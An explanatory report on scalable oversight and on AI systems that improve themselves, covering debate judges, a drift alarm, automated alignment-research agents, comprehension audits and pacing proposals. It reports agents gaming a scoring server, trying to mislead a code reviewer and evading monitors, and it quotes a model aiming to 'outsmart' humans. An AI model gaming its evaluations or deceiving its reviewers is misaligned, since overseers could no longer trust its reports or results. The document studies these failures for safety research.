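Cooperation between AI advisers may suit the weakest judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With the weakest judge, this method did 6.3% better than debate on average. With two stronger judges, it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because those judges could learn from the conflict. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

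*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is more troubling for the idea of replacing human judges. If this result holds generally, debate could help people supervise AI but could not overcome their limited speed and numbers. The experimenters may have confused the AI judges by asking them to answer from an assigned point of view and also to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. Some of the debaters were also only slightly more capable than the judges, so the experiment was a limited test of supervising much stronger systems.

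Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### A self-improvement loop with a drift alarm

Debate judges one answer at a time, but a learner may also change gradually, with no single answer looking wrong. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a self-improvement loop that watches for this. A small language model answers a task, and software scores the answer, checks it against a list of constraints, and measures how far it has moved from the model's original answer. The software then puts this feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop stops when any of these things happens:

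- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the measured drift passes a threshold;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high;
- an answer satisfies none of the constraints;
- the loop reaches its limit of about 20 cycles.

The drift measure combines four kinds of change, each on a scale that starts at 0 for no change:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution of answers + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

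The researchers chose these weights, and a threshold of 0.44, to match human judgments about which answers had drifted. They then ran the loop on 189 tasks:

| Tasks (63 of each) | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

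Performance in code and mathematics, where right answers are easy to check, improved much more than truthfulness. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. The loop also flagged one task where the model kept switching between two strategies and losing its earlier gains.

It is hard to say how much the safeguards contributed, because the researchers did not run the same loop without them. The experiment also tests a mild form of self-improvement, since each cycle changes the model's prompt but not its weights.

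Sahoo and colleagues advise developers to save a copy at every cycle so that they can roll back bad changes, and to have people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles. They did not test either measure. In their experiments, tasks took about eight cycles on average to settle, so a review at the tenth cycle would usually have come after improvement had stopped. They suggest human checks between cycles for high-stakes uses, but these checks would bring back the delay that automatic supervision is meant to avoid.

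The drift measure could detect some changes that nobody defined in advance. It compares each answer with the original, so it might rise if the model began answering in another language, even if no constraint mentioned languages. But the size of a change in the text does not always match how serious the change is. Suppose an answer about a medicine changes from "safe for children" to "not safe for children", and the software rates the two versions as 95% similar in meaning. The formula for change in meaning, (1 − similarity)/2, gives 0.025, which adds only 0.38 × 0.025 ≈ 0.01 to the drift score. Rearranging a correct answer so that every structural feature doubled would add 0.21, even if the answer remained correct.

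The measure would also miss a change that did not affect answers to these tasks, such as a new willingness to deceive people when the stakes were high. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the measure might succeed. They add that if the original model already has bad aims, the software will only measure how far the model moves from those aims.

### Claude as a safety researcher

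AI could also help by inventing better ways to supervise AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude work on weak-to-strong training. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared results on a forum. They proposed methods, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server that scored them. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a correctly trained student. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

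Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method was less successful on other tasks, with results of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no statistically significant improvement.

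The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their overall score, so an agent could change one uncertain answer, submit again, and learn from the new score which answer was right. On some coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they did not need the weak teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

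In August, Chen and colleagues gave Claude a broader task. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy behavior from a stronger model. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

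Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven areas where people submitted one. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

Another copy of Claude reviewed each method's code before it ran, and a monitor using the same model later looked for cheating. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly cases where an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But the count includes only what the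 monitor found, and a monitor may share the blind spots of an agent that uses the same model.

The experiment closest to a chain of supervisors used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus after Anthropic's full training. The result is impressive for so little data, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version of Opus had already received some safety training.

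These experiments show that AI can search quickly for methods once people have decided what to measure. People chose the ten behaviors, and the benchmarks provided an external check. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through a long period of further reinforcement learning. Another version of their report has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

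Much safety research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage their work would probably produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, and that these errors would be harder for people to spot than human errors. For example, an agent might correctly report that a model passed every honesty test and then wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

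### A tower of supervisors

Byrnes considers a tower of AI systems in which each one supervises a slightly more capable one above it. He also mentions a pyramid, in which several weaker systems together supervise a stronger one. He calls this a healthy idea for brainstorming but doesn't see how to make it work.

One objection is that reading another system's thoughts takes too long. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI could not follow the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time, and probably could not do so even if it ran 1,000 times faster.

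The best reply is that a supervisor does not have to read everything. In a debate, the opponent directs the judge to the step that matters. The predictors in Byrnes's own design score thoughts without following the reasoning behind them. A supervisor can also test a claim instead of reading the thoughts that led to it, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person accepts an AI's answer only after it passes a series of checks. Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, whatever has happened before. Its chance of passing ten is:

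0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The multiplication helps the supervisor here, but it works against them in a chain of supervisors. Checks with a known error rate are hard to find, especially since the AI's answers can influence which questions the person asks next. Such checks are easier to find for a calculation than for a business strategy. Testing claims is also less useful for revealing a plan that the AI never mentions.

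Byrnes's other objection is that if each system is trustworthy because a trustworthy system supervised it, the first one must have become trustworthy in some other way. Byrnes thinks that once people have a safe and powerful AI, they would probably do better to use it directly than to have it control an even more powerful one.

Supporters can answer that the base does not have to be powerful. It could be a person with good tools, or a language model that people have studied for years and that is too weak to do much damage. Sonnet's work on Opus suggests that such a model can at least do useful work on a slightly stronger one. This makes the problem easier but does not remove it, because a weak model can still pass on its faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, and become more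 frequent and less well understood. The move from language models to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects might also be a single large step, with no intermediate systems to supervise.

Continual learning adds a further difficulty because if developers freeze a supervisor after testing it, the learner will still keep improving. On the scale that Engels and colleagues use, a supervisor that starts 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time. If the learner gains 100 points a month, they will be level after two months, and after six the supervisor will win 9% of the time. Developers could let the supervisor keep learning too, but then they would need some way to supervise it.

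## The view that development should wait for human understanding

If an AI system is improving faster than its supervisors can follow, its developers can try to speed up the supervision or slow down the system. Some researchers argue that AI should improve no faster than people can understand it, because people who approve a change without understanding it are not overseeing it.

### The Beijing statement

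In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist.

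The rule also covers AI that builds new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid it by having an AI design its successor. The signatories would require developers to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked developers to demonstrate this to their own governments.

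The signatories did not define approval, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a continual learner, which improves itself whenever it makes a useful change to its weights. Requiring a person to approve every change would make continual learning too slow to be useful, but a single approval at the start would permit any change the system made later.

Bodkin and colleagues, who want developers to follow the statement, argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. A manager who reads only the title of a 3,000-line change and clicks "approve" has given explicit approval but knows almost nothing about the change.

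### More code than people can read

This problem has grown quickly at Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reported that Claude's share of its new code had risen from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80%. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. But the number of lines is a reasonable measure of how much there is to read, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck.

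A rough calculation shows why. If engineers spent a fifth of their time reviewing code in 2024, giving eight times as much code the same attention per line would take:

8 × 1/5 = 1.6 times their whole working week

They therefore have to read faster, read less, or hand over some of the reading. Anthropic has handed some of it to an automated Claude reviewer, which checks every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the result is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if people stopped reading, because nobody counted the bugs that people catch and the AI reviewer misses.

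Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it. It is hard to keep up with because there is so much of it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code now.

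Open-source software provides broader evidence because its review records are public. Bodkin and colleagues compared proposed code changes at 224 organizations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with changes from late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor's output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of changes in which the researchers found no trace of AI, as they had in 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was usually about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

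The amount of comment fell much further. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. Much of this fall may come from the increase in code. If reviewers had written exactly as many comments as before about each contributor's work, spread over 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to:

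1 / 2.83 ≈ 35%

This suggests that reviewers are commenting about as much as they used to and have not kept up with the growth. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them. The figures for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk are stronger evidence. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by the end of the study. In projects that were active throughout, the final share was about 40%.

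### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular figures on how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to see how fast AI is building its next version. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report on KSL, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. It worked with people on most of the rest, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

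Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. All the work that Claude led could therefore have had the explicit human approval and assistance called for in the Beijing statement.

Anthropic also relied on Claude to measure how much of its AI research Claude was doing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The resulting figure of 26% may still be right, but a person would have to repeat some of the ratings to know how accurate it is.

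The oversight figures show more clearly how little of this work people see. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened each action before the agent took it and blocked roughly 21,000 in the month, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Other software examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. It passed the 50 most urgent to people, or one in 2,000. People depend on the software to choose those 50, though it may well choose the right ones.

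### Losing the skill to supervise

People who supervise machines can also become worse at it. Bodkin and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating a process can make it harder to oversee because the overseers lose their skills. For example, a pilot who rarely flies by hand gets little practice, yet has to take over when the autopilot cannot handle the conditions.

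Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related effect in programmers. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library new to all of them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI. The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

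The largest difference was on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Developers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which the researchers think is how they learned.

How developers used the assistant mattered a great deal:

| How they used it | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
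| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

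The developers without AI averaged about 65%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, so those who asked the AI only about concepts learned as much as those who didn't use it. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Still, the table suggests that understanding AI-written code need not take long. The two people who questioned the assistant about its code took less than five minutes longer than those who just accepted it.

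The experiment shows that people can fail to gain a skill when AI does the work. Bainbridge was concerned with people losing skills they already have, which would take months or years to test. Shen and Tamkin also used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026. They expect the effect to be greater with agents, because people using agents don't have to think about the task to write a series of questions.

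### An examination without AI

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits as a remedy. Auditors test the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself. The work might be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did most of the labor.

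1. Outside auditors spend time learning the company's systems, then follow its research as it happens.
2. They choose some work at random and some because there are signs that nobody looked at it closely.
3. They study the code and records before telling the contributors.
4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that contributors have little time to cram.
5. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.
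6. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, based on what the contributors understood when they approved the work.

The rule against AI help would need enforcing. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, after a stricter warning, 25% still did.

Auditors would look for different depths of understanding in different areas:

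- Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves, and the process they followed.
- They need to be familiar with the main findings and how they analyzed the results.
- They need only a limited understanding of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. Nobody has to know more about this than the field as a whole.

One contributor can answer for the others, so a team passes if someone understands each important part. If the only expert on a system leaves, the rest would have a fixed period, such as two months, to learn it before they could change it further.

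After a failed audit, the contributors would have to stop developing the work. Until they understood it properly, the company could not release any system that depended on it, even for internal use. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its right to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected systems. Individual contributors would face no penalty, so they would have less reason to bluff.

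Random sampling makes it possible to detect a general loss of understanding with few audits. If f is the share of work that would fail and auditors examine n pieces:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and the auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Random sampling is much less useful for finding one dangerous change. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including any particular one. To find it, the auditors would have to notice something suspicious about it.

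Outside auditors may also learn more than they can publish. When the evaluator METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What an audit leaves unread

A team could pass a comprehension audit without being able to tell what its model had learned. For example, engineers who train a model to handle refunds might be able to explain every line of their code, where the data came from, how they scored the answers and which tests the model failed. But the model sometimes invents a refund policy, and they don't know why. The team should still pass, because they know about the fault and nobody in the field could explain its cause.

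Bodkin and colleagues have a good reason for setting the standard there, since a stricter one would stop all work on large neural networks. But with this standard, the audits mainly protect people's understanding of the learning algorithm and the software around it. That protection would be most valuable if AI were writing the learning algorithms of its own successors.

The audits would be less useful for a system that improves just by running for longer. Its engineers could pass an audit on the day they started it, and if nobody changed the code afterward, there would be no new work to audit. Auditors could treat each month of learning as new work, but most of their questions would concern the model's internals, where the audits require the least understanding. Bodkin and colleagues describe their proposal as an early warning and a safety brake, and accept that it would not make automated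 AI research safe.

### Delays, a ban and a legal duty

Anthropic has adopted weaker limits. In September 2026, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with two concrete steps.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei suggested that AI companies in general should wait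 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters expect modest effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that AI Futures Project forecasters estimated the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126. A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to every new model, but the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these numbers depend on a model of events that have not happened yet, so the comparison between them is more informative than the exact number of days.

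Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

Unlike these delays, a pause after a failed audit ends only when people can explain the work. A 14-day wait ends on schedule, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The two could be combined, so that a company could not use a new model for research until its developers had passed an audit. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, as listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators would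 be well placed to carry out comprehension audits, although Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to let such evaluators test what staff understand.

The strongest limit under discussion is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the ban would reach systems already in use. Reason also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

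Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the article is vague about how deep this understanding must be. It is also aimed at people who oversee a finished product, such as an official using AI to assess applications. Rules of this kind do little about a model that a company uses only internally, to build the next one.

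| Limit | What it would hold back | What people must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Copying and self-improvement without approval and assistance | Not specified |
| Comprehension audits | Work that its contributors cannot explain | Design, code, process and results, but not model internals |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to make later models more capable | Nothing |
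| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, its listed precursors and advanced development | The ban depends on a system's traits, not on anyone's understanding |
| Article 14 | High-risk systems that people cannot properly oversee | Capabilities and limitations, to an unspecified depth |

### The cost of waiting

Slower development would delay benefits as well as risks. The think tank IFP mentions economic growth and cures for diseases among the benefits, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. IFP suggests limiting this loss by acting only if automated AI research passes a threshold that signals severe risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to other goals, such as spreading existing AI. For example, a hospital could still start using current models while development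 of the next one was delayed.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Failing an audit would be a bigger burden than undergoing one, because a gap in understanding could delay an important release for weeks. A company could reduce that risk by making sure its staff understood their work from the start.

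A deeper objection is that people don't need to understand something to use it safely. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, relying on its results. This is a strong argument for judging a fixed system by its test results. It applies less well to a system that keeps learning, because that system, unlike aspirin, can change after it is tested. Others would rely on AI supervisors to understand the system, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be an adequate substitute.

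### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits may fall behind. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by delaying six weeks, and if the AI Futures Project is right, the world would gain only two or three days. Anthropic argued similarly in June that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

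In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The developers would also have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

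Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause anyway, as soon as possible, to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A little evidence suggests that China might be interested in a slowdown. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists in Beijing presented their red lines to them in 2024, though it is far easier for a government to support a statement than to stop a training run.

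Competition is less of an obstacle to comprehension audits, since one company can adopt them without waiting for the others. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid widespread failures that nobody can explain. Bodkin and colleagues still expect pressure to weaken the audits over time, and would eventually like governments to require them.

### Where to draw the line

It is hard to say how much self-improvement is too much. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's 26% figure is an example. A company might be safe at 50% if its staff studied everything Claude did, or unsafe at 10% if they studied nothing. A limit of 30% could also encourage staff to split a task into smaller requests so that Claude appeared to be collaborating instead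 of leading.

Comprehension audits test directly whether people understand the work, so they don't require a limit on automation. Auditors still have to judge how much understanding is enough to pass. Other professions accept such judgments. For example, examiners decide whether someone knows enough to operate a nuclear reactor, even though physics doesn't determine the passing standard. But those examiners can rely on a well-established theory of how reactors work, and no comparable theory exists for large neural networks.

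No AI company has tried such an audit, so nobody knows whether two auditors would usually agree. In the trial that Bodkin and colleagues propose, the auditors would grade each team independently before comparing notes, and their ratings would have to match at least 90% of the time. They admit that if the auditors found no gaps at all, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

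## Can a learner judge its own work?

Comprehension audits assume that someone is responsible for the work an AI system produces. A learner that could reliably tell its good work from its bad work might keep improving without such a person. Several systems already learn with little human judgment. Some use an external checker that is never wrong, others use an imperfect test, and a few have had to rely largely on their own evaluations.

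### The rules of Go

The rules of Go decide who has won every finished game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from those verdicts alone, as Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They started with a neural network whose weights were random and showed it no human games. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeated a loop:

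1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches through 1,600 simulated lines of play, using the network to decide which lines to explore.
2. It saves each position, the share of the search that went to each move, and the final result.
3. It adjusts the network's weights so that the move probabilities get closer to the search's preferences and the prediction gets closer to the real result.

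Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the adjustment reduces this quantity:

error = (result − prediction)² − sum over moves of [search's share × log(network's probability)]

Suppose the network predicts 0.2 and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If an adjustment raises the prediction to 0.5, the term falls to 0.25.

The loop works because the network finds better moves with search than it can pick alone, so it always has stronger play to learn from. The researchers rated the final program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it.

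After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, but not who is ahead in an unfinished one. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate this from the results of finished games, so a learner can develop good judgment without people if something reliable keeps correcting it. But self-play corrects a learner's judgment only about positions that it reaches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo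 at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat their program. KataGo had a serious blind spot that millions of games against itself had not exposed, even though the rules scored every finished game correctly.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers give mathematics a similar signal. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, a person or an AI writes a proof as a kind of program. A small core program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Developers can then give the AI a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one.

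Go gives a beginner much more feedback than theorem proving does, because every game has a winner, whereas nearly all attempts at a hard theorem fail. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and it learns very little from failures that all score 0. AlphaProof partly got around this by training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

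Lean also checks only the statement it receives. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, because no natural number is negative. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. People still have to read the statement carefully, though they don't have to read the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

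OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how far this approach has come. Its models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. Lean allowed the proof to be confirmed without waiting for human referees, but it could not establish that the problem was worth solving. Mathematicians had posed the problem and knew what would follow from a proof.

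### A model that sets its own problems

A system could also learn to choose its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own coding tasks and then solve them, without outside questions or answers.

The same model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program in the language Python and an input for it. Software runs the program to get the correct output. As the solver, the model then tries to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 4 gives 9. There are three kinds of task:

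- Given the program and the 4, predict the 9.
- Given the program and the 9, find an input that produces it.
- Given a short description and examples such as 4 → 9 and 10 → 21, write the program. Further examples, which the solver has not seen, test whether it works.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns its reward for useful difficulty. The solver attempts each new task several times, and then:

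proposer's reward = 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails; otherwise 1 − the share of attempts that succeed

With eight attempts, a task the solver gets right six times earns the proposer 0.25, and a task it gets right once earns 0.875. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues say they aim for tasks of moderate difficulty. Further penalties discourage badly formatted answers. Training then updates the model in both roles, and the loop repeats.

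The researchers tested the trained models on standard benchmarks written by people. A coding model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had trained only on code. Its overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-made examples. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

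Training the proposer to judge difficulty and choose better tasks accounted for only a small part of the gain. In a test on a general model of 7 billion weights, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training the solver but not the proposer still raised it to 45.4. Python supplied the correct answers in both cases.

People also built much of the system. It began with a model already trained on human text and code. Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three kinds of task and the reward formula. They also wrote filters that rejected programs that used certain risky software packages or gave different outputs when run twice. They gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it.

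Each model gave one answer per benchmark question, so a higher score could mean either that the model had learned to solve new problems or that it more reliably found solutions it could previously have found if given 1,000 attempts. Byrnes cited evidence for the second explanation in other models trained on automatically checked answers.

One model based on Meta's Llama wrote while reasoning that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checked only the answers, so it could not mark this as a problem. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such a system still needs oversight, even if people no longer supply its tasks.

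### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Most practical work has no perfect checker, only tests that catch some mistakes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that the original Gödel machine required with tests of this kind. Their system is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files, and it can edit its own code. It improves by repeating these steps:

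1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies logs of its past attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent tries ten coding tasks, then more if it does well enough.
4. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit software. Otherwise the system discards it.

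Because the archive also keeps mediocre agents, a change that is unhelpful at first can become useful later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, learned to make several attempts at a task, and used another model to choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues had the same unchanging agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. That is good evidence that the agents were getting better at improving themselves, as well as at solving the benchmark tasks. The best design also worked with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19% to 59.5%.

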